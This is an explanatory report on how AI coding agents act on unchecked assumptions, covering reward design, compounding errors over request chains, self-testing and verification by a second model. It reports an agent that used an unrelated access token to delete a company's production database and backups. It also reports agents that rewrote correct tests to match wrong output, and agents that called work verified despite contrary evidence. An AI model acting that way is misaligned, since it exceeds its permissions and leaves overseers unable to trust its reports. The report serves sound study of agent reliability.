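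When the score counted only correct refusals, the share of fully correct responses rose from 45.3% to 93.8% on the command-line tasks used in the search. After a similar search on customer-service tasks, correct refusals on new tasks stayed at 25.0%, while success on tasks that the agent could complete fell from 59.4% to 28.1%. A version chosen for both refusals and completed tasks kept the 59.4% success rate. Each figure for new tasks comes from one attempt at each of 32 tasks, so small differences mean little, but the agent's behaviour clearly followed what the score counted.

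### Lucky assumptions and costly checks

Reinforcement learning for agents often rewards only the final result. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (Sin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a game in which an agent lifts cups to find a red cylinder. The agent has lifted cups 1 and 3 without finding it, so the cylinder is under cup 2 or cup 4. If the agent guesses cup 4 and is right, it earns the same basic reward as an agent that lifted another cup first. A common training method then gives every step of the winning run, including the guess, equal credit.

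Averaged over many games, looking earns more reward than guessing. Guessing between two cups wins half the time, while lifting one more cup almost always wins. But the model has to learn this from individual runs, which gets harder as its guesses improve. An agent that assumes the index exists, and is right in nine runs out of ten, gets rewarded in those nine. If the reward also shrinks as a run gets longer, as in the formula Sin and colleagues use, a check that reduces the reward by more than a tenth isn't worth making.

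Sin and colleagues tested another kind of reward, using a training simulator that can determine which answers the agent's observations still allow. Their reward penalizes an answer that comes too early, even if it happens to be correct. In the cup game, naming cup 4 scores about −7 wherever the cylinder is, while lifting another cup scores about 0. They trained three small models that process images and text, and tested them on new versions of the training games. An answer counted as premature if the evidence gave it less than a 95% chance of being right. The share of premature answers fell from 64–95% before training to 35–43% afterwards. One model went from 3.6 observations per game to 8.3, and its accuracy rose from 24.5% to 36.2%.

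This is direct evidence that a reward can make an agent look longer before it commits to an answer. When the researchers rewarded only the model's written list of possible answers, and not its choice of action, accuracy on those games stayed at about the untrained level. But the experiment doesn't show that outcome rewards caused the early answers, because the models answered too early even before training. It also doesn't show that the same reward would work on real software, where no simulator can list every possible state of a company's server.

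Outcome rewards can also produce careful agents. Ding and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the file-reading task with a reward for the correct answer, reduced for each test and each run of the code. The trained model still tested before coding every time, even when the penalty for running the code was so small that guessing would have been sensible. Training raised its accuracy from 95.8% to 99.7% and reduced its average number of tests from 2.67 to 2.13.

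*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports something similar for models that judge other agents' work. Rewarding only the final verdict made them 2.5 to 5.4 percentage points better at locating the first error in a run. The gains were smaller than in mathematics, where judging an answer usually means checking each line. An agent may fail because it left out an action or gathered too little evidence, and a skipped check leaves no obviously wrong step for training to correct.

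The number of checks an agent can make also matters. Nakayashiki (2026) varied this limit in *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*. Six models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, received six one-line notes from earlier work and had to choose a business strategy. One note said that a targeted discount had lost customers and that nobody should use it again. The agents could look up the original records behind only some of the notes. They looked up the record behind the discount note in 17.0% of cases when allowed two look-ups, and in 88.7% when allowed four. Picking notes at random would give 33% and 67%.

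A tight budget therefore reduced the number of checks and also pushed agents away from the note that ruled out an option and toward other notes. In the main experiment, where the limit was two, every agent used both look-ups, so a general reluctance to check doesn't explain why agents neglected that note.

Telling an agent how much of its tool-use budget remains may help it use the budget well. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) describes runs in which Gemini 2.5 Pro was given this information and investigated further because it had enough budget left. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often this happens.

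### Earlier sentences as evidence

Once the agent writes that the orders table has an index, the sentence stays in the prompt for later steps. Its wording doesn't show whether it came from a tool result or a guess. Twenty steps later, the model may treat it as established and rely on it without checking.

Nakayashiki tested how the content of a note affects checking. When the note about the discount included the bad result and the ban, agents looked up its source in 20.1% of 900 cases. When neutral text replaced the result and the ban, they looked it up in 66.9%. In a second run with new wording, the rates were 23.1% and 72.9%.

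When a later record had withdrawn the ban, agents still followed the outdated note in 116 of 150 cases. When the experimenter redirected one of their two look-ups to the later record, the number of decisions that matched it rose from 34 to 145 out of 150. The agents could use the correction, but they usually hadn't looked it up.

Agents may be less likely to check a statement that sounds settled. Or they may check the notes that support the plan they already favour, and removing the ban turns the note into support for the discount. Nakayashiki's experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. The notes also came from an inherited memory, so the experiment is closer to an agent taking over someone else's work than to an agent rereading its own remark from five steps earlier.

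Research on how a model's own text affects it has mostly measured whether earlier errors lead to more errors, an effect that *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) studies as "self-conditioning". Based on an analysis of failed agent runs, the paper estimates that something similar happened in about 20% of failures on the GAIA research questions, 33% on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and 48% on ALFWorld, a simulated household. It cautions that judging whether individual steps were correct is subjective on these tasks. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) adds that the experiments establishing the effect used planted histories and gave the model no environment to consult. Those experiments show that earlier mistakes can harm later output, but not that an agent skips an available check because it mistakes its own guess for a finding.

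A model's earlier text can also help it stay uncertain. Sin and colleagues took models with no further training and had them list the remaining possible answers before each action, then showed them their latest list at the next turn. This raised accuracy by 3.8 percentage points on average. On the games used for training, premature answers fell for two of the three models, in one case from 81% to 64%, and rose slightly for the third. If the list still includes cups 2 and 4, the model can see that the question is open, whereas an earlier sentence stating that an index exists makes the question look settled.

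### Estimating the risk or acting on it

An agent that skips the index check may wrongly put the chance of error at 1 in 10,000. Skipping would be reasonable if that estimate were right, so the agent needs better information about the risk. Or it may correctly put the chance at 10% and skip the check anyway, in which case it needs something that makes it run the check.

There is good evidence that models fail to act on doubts they have expressed. In experiments by Sin and colleagues, untrained models sometimes wrote that several answers were still possible and then committed to one. Depending on the model and the benchmark, they did this on 3% to 68% of the turns where they listed several possible answers and had too little evidence to choose between them. Training cut this to between 0.1% and 2.2%. It didn't consistently make the lists more accurate, so the models had mainly learned to follow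 their own stated doubts.

Chen and colleagues found a similar gap in a much stronger model. Before any search for better instructions, GPT-5.5 identified the obstacle in 54 of 64 impossible command-line tasks (84.4%) but responded fully correctly in only 26 (40.6%). The gap somewhat overstates the failure to act, because a fully correct response also had to give the right reason for stopping. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a study of faulty runs, found 68 in which the record contained evidence of the agent's mistake before the problem became visible. Agents acted on that evidence in 7 runs. In 19 others, an agent acknowledged the evidence but carried on. For example, a verifier noted that distances to gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. In 41 runs, no agent mentioned the evidence.

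Models also often misjudge what they know. Ding and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B how confident it was that it could answer factual questions without looking anything up. Its stated confidence differed from its accuracy by 0.618 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Since only 22.6% of its unaided answers were correct, most of that gap must be overconfidence. Adjusting the stated confidence using results from other questions reduced the gap to 0.029.

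*The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) found that access to web search made agents more overconfident, while tools that run code made them less so. It attributes the difference to search results being noisy and code giving a definite answer. By this account, listing a table's indexes should improve an agent's judgement more than reading a web page about how such tables are usually indexed.

Ding and colleagues also tested what happens when a model receives good estimates. In a simple game, one of three boxes held a prize, and the agent could open a box to check it or commit to one, with each check reducing the prize. Qwen3-8B followed the optimal strategy in 94% of games when it was told how likely each box was to hold the prize, compared with 23% when it wasn't. This shows that the model could weigh the risk of a wrong choice against the smaller prize, but the comparison exaggerates the role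 of bad estimates, because an agent that wasn't given the probabilities had no way to work them out.

The benefit was much smaller in more realistic tasks. On factual questions, corrected confidence estimates raised the average reward from 0.283 to 0.293, and the model looked things up 65.3% of the time instead of 61.4%. In the box game, the probabilities helped only when the model could reason before answering. Without reasoning, it followed the best strategy in 20% of games. *MIRROR* (2026), a benchmark of models' knowledge of their own abilities, found no reduction in failures from telling models their strengths and weaknesses. It concludes that the remedy is structure outside the model, not better self-knowledge.

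The balance between the two failures probably varies by task. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) finds that failures to act on a recognized need for a tool can account for more errors than failures to recognize the need. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) measures both by first asking the agent which tools a task requires, without letting it use them, and then giving it the task and recording which ones it calls. In the index example, an experimenter could ask the agent whether it needs to see the table's structure before rewriting the query. An agent that says yes but doesn't look when given the job has failed to act, while one that says no has misjudged the need.

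In Nakayashiki's experiments, one added sentence told agents to prefer checking notes that state a limit on an option they are considering. It gave them no probabilities, but with two look-ups it raised the share of decisions that fitted the current record by 89.3 percentage points. Showing the date of the latest record beside each note had no clear effect on which notes agents checked. The instruction suited this scenario unusually well because the outdated note limited the option that the situation made tempting. An agent that silently assumes an index exists has no such note to prompt a check.

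## What happens to the work built on an unchecked assumption?

Suppose a job rests on twenty independent assumptions, each 95% likely to be true. The chance that all twenty are true is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so an agent will get at least one wrong in nearly two thirds of such jobs. For a 90% chance that all twenty are true, each would have to be about 99.5% likely.

Real assumptions are often not independent. All twenty might depend on one fact, such as which server the agent is connected to. If the agent is 95% likely to be right about the server, there is a 95% chance that all twenty hold, compared with 36% if they were independent. But if it is wrong, all twenty are false, which makes a failed job much worse.

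Mistakes are also not independent if one makes the next more likely. The share of jobs with no mistakes is still 36%, because the effect begins only after the first mistake, but the other 64% turn out worse. Cuadron and Gupta measured this effect in software projects.

### Correct steps from a wrong premise

An agent that wrongly believes the orders table has an index on customer_id can still do a lot of sound work. It rewrites a query to filter on that column and confirms that it returns the same rows as before. It then schedules the query to run every hour, because it expects it to be fast, and updates the documentation. The rows match because a missing index affects only a query's speed, and on a small test database even the speed may look fine. Each step follows from the one before, and somebody who reviewed any one of them would find little wrong with it.

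Cuadron and Gupta trace a case in cleo, a Python library for building command-line programs. GPT-5.6 had added three decorators, which are labels placed above a function to change how the program treats it. Two of them, when used alone, turned the function into a command, as requested. The next request, sent in a new conversation, was to make the three decorators work together on one function.

The model searched the project's history for older behaviour to preserve. The latest change, which was the model's own work on the previous request, had introduced the decorators, so the model concluded that there was "no earlier decorator contract to preserve". It redesigned the decorators, ran the project's visible tests, and reported the work complete. The new feature worked, but the two decorators no longer created a command when used alone, and they stayed broken through the remaining eleven requests.

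This is a borderline case of an unverified assumption. The model could see what each decorator did alone, but it could not see the earlier request, which would have shown that somebody wanted that behaviour. It could still have kept the behaviour to be safe, and five of the other nine models passed the same request on their first attempt. The researchers chose this case for its clarity, but in 38.5% of the first failures they recorded, the agent's code passed every test of the new request and broke only something that had worked before, so testing the new feature alone would have missed the failure.

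### Twenty requests in a row

The cleo case comes from BOBA-Bench, a benchmark that the two Amazon researchers built from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. It has 280 chains of 20 requests each, and each request corresponds to a change that the project's developers once made. Three versions of Claude Opus, with GLM-5.2 as a fallback, wrote the original descriptions of the requests using the tests that the developers had added with each change. The agent sees the description but never the tests.

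After the agent submits its code for one request, the next request arrives in a fresh conversation and starts from whatever code the agent left behind. Nobody tells the agent that the requests form a chain or whether its submission passed. The researchers call it a silent miss when the agent submits a request as complete but the code fails that request's hidden tests.

Ten models, including Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3, each attempted every chain eight times. On average, these models complete 95% of requests individually, but only 51% of their chains ended with a project that passed every test. Rates ranged from 39% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 67% for Opus 5.5. Some of the successful chains included mistakes that the agent later repaired. The average was just under 40% under a stricter count, which requires every request to pass when first submitted and nothing to break at any point.

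The strict result is close to the 36% from the opening arithmetic, and the same kind of arithmetic fits each model individually. For each model, Cuadron and Gupta calculated how often a chain with no mistakes so far picked up its first one. For Opus 5.5 this was about 2.8% per request, which compounds to a 56.8% chance of a perfect chain. The measured share on first attempts was 55.7%. For all ten models, the calculated and measured shares were within three percentage points of each other. The risk of a first mistake therefore stays roughly constant along a chain, and most chains that fall short of perfect do so because they contain many requests.

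Repeated attempts at the same chain are far from independent. Opus 4.8 completes 39% of chains per attempt, and over eight attempts it completed 60% of chains at least once. If the attempts were independent, that figure would be 98%. Different models also tend to fail in the same places. When two models both failed a chain, they first failed on the same request 45% of the time, compared with 5% if the positions were unrelated.

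Some of these shared failures may be due to flaws in the benchmark. A model that reran disputed cases attributed 795 of 4,787 failures to the hidden tests, sometimes because a test required more than the request stated. No human has yet reviewed the descriptions of the requests.

### Who wrote the earlier code

Completion rates may be low because agents write code that is hard to extend. To test this, the researchers prepared two versions of a project at the same point in its history. The developers had written the code for all the earlier requests in one version, and the agent had written it in the other, retrying each request until the code passed that request's hidden tests. The agent then attempted the next request on both versions.

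Who wrote the code made little difference to the success rate. Across eleven models, the rate was on average one percentage point lower on the agent's code than on the developers' code, and the results ranged from 3.6 points lower to 0.8 points higher. Opus 5.5 succeeded 96.5% of the time on the developers' code and 95.9% on its own. The difference was statistically clear for only three models, Claude Opus 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2, which did three to four points worse on the agent's code.

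This comparison leaves out the 40 to 64 of the 140 projects, depending on the model, where the agent never got the earlier requests right. Agents might leave worse code to build on in those harder projects. The result does show that correct code from an agent is nearly as good to build on as correct code from a person.

### After an unnoticed mistake

In another experiment, the researchers took silent misses from earlier runs and let the agent continue as if nothing were wrong. They counted a failure only when the next request's own tests failed, so the old mistake did not count twice. For comparison, they measured how often the same model failed a request after passing the previous one.

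As a control for three models, they also restored the project to the developers' own correct code at the point of the mistake and had each model attempt the same next request.

| Model | Failure after a request that passed | Failure after a silent miss | Failure on the same requests, from the developers' code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.8% | 21.8% | 13.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4.3% | 28.5% | 13.5% |
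| Kimi K3 | 9.6% | 25.0% | 5.6% |
| GPT-5.6 | 16.9% | 30.4% | Not tested |
| GLM-5.2 | 11.9% | 29.3% | Not tested |

After one unnoticed mistake, the failure rate rose on average from about 9% to 27%. But the first two columns cover different requests, and the ones that follow a mistake may be harder. Difficult requests probably come in clusters, so a model that fails one might well fail the next even if the earlier code were correct.

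The control partly supports this objection. Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra failed more often on these requests even when they started from the developers' code, so harder requests account for about 9 points of each model's rise. They explain none of the rise for Kimi K3. Starting from the developers' code still reduced failures by 9, 15 and 19 points for the three models. On average, building on the mistake accounts for about 14 points of the 19-point rise.

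That estimate is rough because each model had only two attempts per request from the developers' code, and the reasoning settings for Fable 5 and Kimi K3 differed between the two conditions. The 95% interval for Fable 5 runs from −2 to 20 points, so its result alone doesn't rule out that the mistake had no effect. The intervals for the other two models exclude zero.

The harm seems to come from the faulty code rather than the conversation. An agent may treat its own earlier statements as evidence, so starting a new conversation could in principle help it recover. The researchers gave three models the same broken code in a new conversation, without telling them about the mistake. Failures did not clearly fall for any of the models, and they rose by about 4 points for Fable 5. A new conversation removes the agent's claim that its work was correct, but the faulty code is still there for the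 next request.

The rise also appeared when the next request did not touch the code containing the mistake. In those cases, the difference from the developers' code was between 14 and 26 points, although the estimates are imprecise. The new code may have depended on the faulty part without changing it, but the experiment doesn't establish how the mistake caused the rise.

### Wrong code and unchecked code

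Cuadron and Gupta conclude that verification matters more than authorship. The effect sizes support this, since authorship lowers performance by about one point and an unnoticed mistake lowers it by 9 to 19. However, they compared correct code with code they knew to be wrong. Unchecked code that happens to be right would be as good a base as checked code, so the experiment measures the harm from a mistake, which is greater than the average harm from skipping a check.

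The average harm from skipping the check also depends on how often agents make mistakes. In the main runs, agents introduced a new failure on 8.6% of requests. If each one adds 14 percentage points to the risk of failing the next request, skipping the check adds about 1.2 points on average. That is small for a single request, but a mistake is usually still there when later requests arrive. Of the tests that failed at some point in a chain, only 27% passed again, typically within one or two requests. Most of the others were still failing at the end.

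An outside check lets an agent fix a mistake before building on it. When the researchers told agents only that verification had failed and gave them one attempt at a repair, the five models in the earlier table fixed between 29% and 45% of their mistakes. They failed the next request 3% to 12% of the time after a successful repair, about as often as after a request that had passed, and 23% to 31% of the time after an unsuccessful repair. This difference probably exaggerates the benefit of a repair, because the mistakes an agent can fix are likely to be in easier parts of a project.

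### From one mistake to several

Each accumulated mistake roughly doubles the odds of failing the next request. Odds are the chance of failure divided by the chance of success, so a 20% failure rate means odds of 1 to 4. One mistake would raise those odds to about 1 to 2, which is a 33% failure rate. The rate would reach about 50% after two mistakes and 67% after three.

The five models that continued after a silent miss started from a lower baseline, about 10%. Their measured failure rates follow the doubling rule closely when averaged:

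| Unrepaired mistakes in the project | Doubling the odds from 10% | Measured average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% |
| One | 18% | 18% |
| Two | 31% | 33% |
| Three | 47% | 43% |
| Four | 64% | 67% |

These figures do not show that each mistake doubles the odds. A project with four unrepaired mistakes is usually hard and late in its chain, with an agent that was already struggling. Cuadron and Gupta therefore call the progression descriptive. Unlike the single-mistake comparison, it has no control to separate these effects. The count is still a useful warning, since an agent building on several known failures is likely to fail again, whatever the reason.

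In the main runs of all ten models, the failure rate rose somewhat less steeply. It averaged 6.5% when the work built on no failed requests, 11.7% when it built on one, 17.6% with two and 26.4% with three or more.

The projects were also small, with a median of 424 lines of code at the start, and the longest run of requests that used one another's code was typically six. The results may not apply to large systems with more connections between their parts. Some mistakes also came from faulty logic or from leaving out part of a request, rather than from an unverified assumption.

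### A deleted database

A wrong assumption can also do all its damage in one step. PocketOS makes booking software for car-rental companies. In April 2026, its founder, Jeremy Crane, reported that an agent had deleted the company's production database, which held customers' live data. Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing* quotes his account at length.

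The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine task in staging, a separate environment for trying out changes, it found that its credentials did not match. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, which is a storage area, at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. It looked for an access token, found one in an unrelated file, and used it to send the command. The deletion took nine seconds and also destroyed the backups stored on the volume.

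When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion "would be scoped to staging only", had not checked whether the environments shared the volume, and had not read Railway's documentation. By this account, the guess meets all three conditions for an unverified assumption. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of why it acted, because it may only be a plausible story that fits the outcome. But the agent did delete the volume while working on staging, so it acted as though the deletion was safe.

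The agent's guess was one of three false beliefs. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and said he did not know it could also delete volumes. According to Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds*, he also did not know that Railway kept the backups on the same volume as the data. If any one of these beliefs had been true, PocketOS would have kept its database or at least a recent copy.

Independence also fails for the backups. Suppose a company has a 1% chance each year of losing its database and a 1% chance of losing its backups. On average, it loses both once in 10,000 years if the losses are independent, but once in 100 years if the database and backups are on one volume and the danger is that somebody deletes that volume.

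At first, the newest backup PocketOS could recover was three months old, so its customers were missing all reservations made since then. The disruption lasted about 30 hours, as Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. Crane later confirmed that the company had its data back.

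## Can a model catch its own unchecked assumptions?

An agent that repairs a mistake before building on it avoids much of the later damage, but it has to find the mistake first. The simplest way to look for it is to have the model check its own work. It can reread what it wrote, write and run tests, or list its assumptions before acting and check each one. Agents already check a lot. In a November 2026 study of scientific code, all 249 runs that ended with a wrong program included some kind of check.

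### What each kind of check can reveal

Suppose the agent has just written that the orders table has an index on `customer_id`. Rereading its work may turn up a requirement or warning it missed, or show that no command output supports the claim about the index. Rereading adds no new information about the live database, so it can reveal that the claim is unverified but not whether it is true.

A model also can't reliably predict what code will do by rereading it. *On the Limits of Execution Traces for Repairing Assertion Failures* (2026) cites earlier findings that language models often mispredict how a program will run and struggle to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback.

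A test can bring in new evidence, depending on where its expected result comes from. Suppose the agent builds a small test database to time its new query. Because it believes the live table has the index, it writes a setup script that creates one. The query runs fast and the test passes, but it would have passed whether or not the live table had the index.

If the agent instead lists its assumptions before editing anything, it might write down that the table has the index and then run `\d orders`. The list contains no new information, but it gives the agent something specific to check in the database.

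Bayes' rule, which updates a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how much a passed test is worth. Let *p* be the chance that a premise is false before the test, and let *d* be the chance that the test passes even though the premise is false. If the test always passes when the premise is true, the chance that the premise is false after a pass is

*pd* / (*pd* + 1 − *p*)

For a premise with a 10% chance of being false, this gives:

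| Chance that the test passes despite a false premise | Chance that the premise is false after a pass |
|---|---|
| 100% | 10% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 5% | 0.6% |

The test database belongs in the first row, because its setup script contains the same assumption as the query. Ten more tests on that database would leave the chance of error at 10%.

### Tests that share the code's mistake

Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, looked for such faults in finite element analysis, which engineers use to calculate how a structure bends or vibrates by dividing it into small pieces. A wrong program in this field can run without errors and produce plausible numbers, so the programmer needs another way to tell that it is wrong.

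The team set 17 tasks, each asking for a Python function that met a detailed description. Six models tried every task five times in each of two scaffolds, OpenHands and SimpleAgent. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. SimpleAgent was a minimal program that let the model run Python code and submit its answer. Hidden tests then compared the submitted function's output with that of a correct solution.

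Of the 1,020 runs, 94 ended without a submission, nearly all because they ran out of budget. Agents submitted correct code in 677 runs and wrong code in 249, so about 27% of the programs they considered ready were wrong. Lack of ability explains only some of these errors. Claude Opus 5 with SimpleAgent had a 96.5% chance of getting a task right at least once in three attempts, but only a 77.1% chance of getting it right all three times. A reliable check would have caught many of the bad attempts.

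Running code helped. The six models averaged 59% when they had to write the function in one go, 70% with SimpleAgent, and 63% with OpenHands, where far more runs ran out of budget.

To find out why the agents' own checks had missed the remaining errors, Hamdi and colleagues gave three other models the record of each failed run and the correct solution. The three models gave identical labels in 104 cases, and GPT-6 Astra decided the other 145. A run could receive several labels.

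| Fault in the agent's checking | Example | Share of the 249 failures |
|---|---|---|
| Left relevant cases untested | GPT-5.6 Sol tested a program only on a perfect cube, and it failed on a distorted shape | 73.1% |
| Relied on checks that were too general | GLM-5.2 confirmed that a matrix was symmetric and took this as a sign that the whole method was correct | 70.3% |
| Put the same error or unvalidated assumption in the code and the expected result | Kimi K3 misinterpreted a material parameter in both | 28.5% |
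| Changed the test, or its reading of the result, to fit the code | Kimi K3 replaced a correct expected stress with one that matched its wrong output | 12.0% |
| Changed the code after testing and did not recheck it | GPT-5.6 Luna edited a formula after its tests had passed, and the new version gave impossible negative values | 6.0% |
| Set the test too loosely | GPT-5.6 Luna allowed an error larger than the expected answer, so an answer of zero would have passed | 4.4% |

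The third row covers 71 runs and corresponds to the test database with the invented index. Kimi K3 calculated its tests' expected results from the same wrong interpretation it used in its code, so those tests passed, but the program failed four of the five hidden tests. Some of these cases are probably misreadings rather than unverified assumptions, since the task description was in the prompt, but a test based on the same misreading as the code also misses the error.

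The labels for this fault were fairly consistent, with a kappa of 0.73. But the first three judges applied the label in 23.4% of their judgements, and Astra's decisions raised the final share to 28.5%. The exact figure therefore depends partly on one model.

Stronger models also made shared errors. These errors appeared in 7 of the 19 failures by Claude Opus 5 (37%) and 11 of the 68 by GPT-5.6 Luna (16%). Because Opus 5 failed much less often, they appeared in a smaller share of its 170 runs than of Luna's 170, at about 4% and 6% respectively.

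In the 30 runs where the agent changed a test or its interpretation of one, it already had evidence of a problem. When a test fails, either the code or the test is wrong, and an agent that wrote both has to decide which. Kimi K3 decided that a correct test was wrong. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) cites separate evidence that agents often modify or get around tests that conflict with the specification.

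For the 15 runs with unchecked late changes, there is a simpler remedy that needs no second model. The scaffold could save the agent's tests and run them on the exact code the agent submits. Fourteen of these runs used SimpleAgent, which accepted a submission if the last piece of code had run without an error, even if the agent then submitted something else.

### Testing a stand-in

An agent can also write a test that is sound but checks the wrong thing. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026), Feng, Wu and colleagues tested 12 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3, on 61 tasks from 34 software projects. A simulated user made an initial request and then added requirements in stages. In the main experiment, the user also reported failures, and the agent had up to two chances per stage to correct them.

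Of 732 runs, 263 failed. In 198 of these (75.3%), the agent either skipped a relevant check of the software as a user would use it or tested a substitute, such as an internal helper function. In one pattern, the agent's test of a data-merging routine passed, but the live service still behaved as before.

That test gave good evidence about the merging routine but didn't check the assumption that the service called it. One request to the live service could have exposed that assumption. An agent working on the nightly job would make a similar mistake if it timed only the new query and never ran the job.

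The 75.3% doesn't mean that a proper check would have prevented three quarters of the failures. Feng and colleagues also recorded a main cause for each failure. In only 57 (21.7%) was it working code that never reached the user, and in another 69 it was that the agent had left the program unable to build or run. The labels come from a single pass through the failed runs, with no second set to check them against. There is no matching count for the successful runs, so agents may skip the same checks when they succeed.

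### Repair after a failed test

When a test exposes a mistake, the agent still has to work out which assumption was wrong. Early research on this problem gave models the tests, so they didn't have to discover that the code had failed.

*Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) compared repairing failed programs with spending the same budget on new ones. On a set of difficult programming problems, GPT-4's pass rate was 1.05 times as high when it wrote 10 programs and attempted one repair of each as when it wrote 20 programs without repairs. When it wrote 2 programs and attempted 10 repairs of each, its pass rate was 0.97 times what it was when it wrote 22 programs without repairs.

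The main difficulty seemed to be diagnosing the error. GPT-4's repairs passed the tests 33.3% of the time when it used its own explanation of what had gone wrong, and 52.6% of the time when a human programmer supplied the explanation. Feedback from a stronger model also helped the weaker models.

Newer models gain more from repair, at least compared with a single attempt. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, Arimbur (2026) gave seven models from 2024 and 2025 up to four repairs each. Every model improved, by 5 to 17 percentage points on one set of easy problems and 16 to 30 on another. The models fixed about 77% of errors caused by an undefined name but only about 45% of those where the program ran and gave a wrong answer. An error message about an undefined name points to the fault, but a wrong answer may not reveal the mistaken premise.

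Part of any such gain comes from having another try. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Verma, 2026) separated the effect of retrying from the effect of seeing the failed attempt, using small coding models. The smallest Qwen model solved 56.6% of problems on its first attempt. With up to eight retries, it solved 68.8% when it saw its failed program and the test results, and 74.9% when it saw only the original problem each time. Retrying from the original problem also used about half as many output tokens. Replacing the test results with a statement that the program was wrong did not change the success rate.

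This is probably because a model tends to stick to what it has already written. Across the three sizes of Qwen model, between 33% and 68% of retries were nearly identical to the previous attempt when the model could see its failed program, compared with 2% to 14% when it couldn't. A failed test is therefore not enough to make a model reconsider its approach. The disadvantage of seeing the failed program shrank as the models improved, and for the largest, with seven billion parameters, there was no clear difference between the methods, so these results don't show that current frontier models would do better to start afresh.

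Much stronger models also have trouble with repairs in larger projects. In the experiment by Feng and colleagues, agents received failure reports at 733 stages where their first response had failed, and they fully corrected only 113 (15.4%) within two revisions. In one run on a networking library, GPT-6 Astra mistook an object representing a worker process for the process's ID number. It still hadn't fixed this after two reports, although eight of the other eleven models passed the task.

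This recovery rate is lower than the 29% to 45% that Cuadron and Gupta found after a single repair attempt. The tasks differed, and Feng and colleagues counted a recovery only if every requirement so far was met, even though each report described at most two problems. Final success was still higher with the reports (64.1%) than without them (51.6%), but agents that received reports used 47% more tokens on average.

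### Stating assumptions before acting

Checking before the first edit avoids some of these difficulties, because the agent has no failed program to defend and nothing yet to undo. *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* divides the process into several prompts:

1. After the agent writes some code, but before the code runs, a model lists its doubts about it. It has to word each doubt so that reading the environment could settle it. If it suspects that part of the task would remain undone, it must say what a read would show in that case.
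2. The model writes a short program that gathers the evidence, and repeats this step if it needs more.
3. It gives a verdict on each doubt. If it confirms none, the code runs as written. Otherwise the agent revises the code.

In the index example, the doubt would be that the orders table has no index on `customer_id`, which the model could check by listing the table's indexes. The doubt needs to be this specific because with a vague one, such as whether the query is efficient, the model would be more likely to just reread the query and approve it.

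Experiments on simpler tasks by Sin and colleagues and by Nakayashiki suggest that such prompts can work, though the gains and the extra work required differed greatly. Listing the remaining possible answers helped untrained models only slightly. Training models to wait for enough evidence helped one of them more, but that model then made more than twice as many observations. Nakayashiki's one-sentence instruction had a large effect without any extra look-ups, but it pointed to the kind of note that mattered in the experiment. A developer writing instructions for an ordinary agent usually won't know which assumption will turn out to be false.

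Training could make the habit more general. *CAST* (2026) describes a method for training tool-using agents in which a group of models judges each action by the information the agent had at the time. An action gets a positive label only if it breaks no rule, uses a suitable tool and contains no "hallucination", which includes unsupported assumptions. An agent that guessed correctly about the index would get a negative label for that step, whereas a reward based on the final result would reinforce the guess. But other models do the checking during training, so the agent can only learn to avoid the assumptions they notice.

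A list of assumptions written during a task has the same limit, because an agent that regards the index as an obvious fact has no reason to list it. The open-source models that Wu tested missed or misdescribed many assumptions even in finished code.

### What a second model could add

Self-checks work best when the agent uses evidence that its own assumption did not influence. For example, it can list the indexes on the live table, run the whole nightly job, or compare a calculation with a published solution. An agent that can do this for a doubtful claim has little need for a second model.

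A second model that doesn't start from the same premise as the agent might help in the harder cases, where the agent doesn't recognize an assumption, builds it into its own test, or has to choose between its code and a test that contradicts it. *Who Verifies the Builder?* points out that programmers are similarly advised not to test their own programs, and that standards for critical software require independent verification. For agents, it distinguishes independence of context from independence of model. A new conversation removes the executor's sentence about the index, but the same model may still make the same guess, whereas a different model may have different habits. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) also supports independent review, which it compares with asking an agent to verify its work and extending the agent's self-checks.

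Hamdi and colleagues tried a version of this on their finite element tasks. One model wrote the code, and another wrote tests from the task description without seeing the source code or the first model's conversation. The tester kept its tests to use on later versions, described any failures to the coder, and alone decided when to submit. In one run, Claude Fable 5.1 wrote a program that matched a known solution almost exactly, but GPT-6 Astra's tests on other shapes and loads exposed two errors. Fable corrected both, and the final program passed the hidden tests.

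When Astra coded and Fable tested, 92.9% of 85 runs produced correct code, and with the roles reversed, 88.2% did. When each model wrote the function in a single attempt, Astra succeeded 82.4% of the time and Fable 87.1%. These comparisons don't isolate the second model's contribution, because neither Astra nor Fable worked alone with the ability to run and revise its code. In SimpleAgent, that ability alone raised the average of the other six models by about 11 points.

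The tester also approved wrong code in 16 of the 170 runs. Fifteen of these runs came from two tasks that require the same difficult formulas for modelling a thin plate. Astra and Fable come from different companies and worked in separate conversations, but on these tasks neither reliably caught the other's mistakes.

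## How can a second model check the first one's assumptions?

A second model can catch the first model's assumption only if its input reveals the assumption or it can inspect the system directly. Existing setups differ in what the second model reads, whether it can query the system, and what it may do with its conclusion.

| Arrangement | What the second model reads | Can it query the system? | What it may do |
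|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor | The whole trajectory so far | No | Give advice, which the executor can reject |
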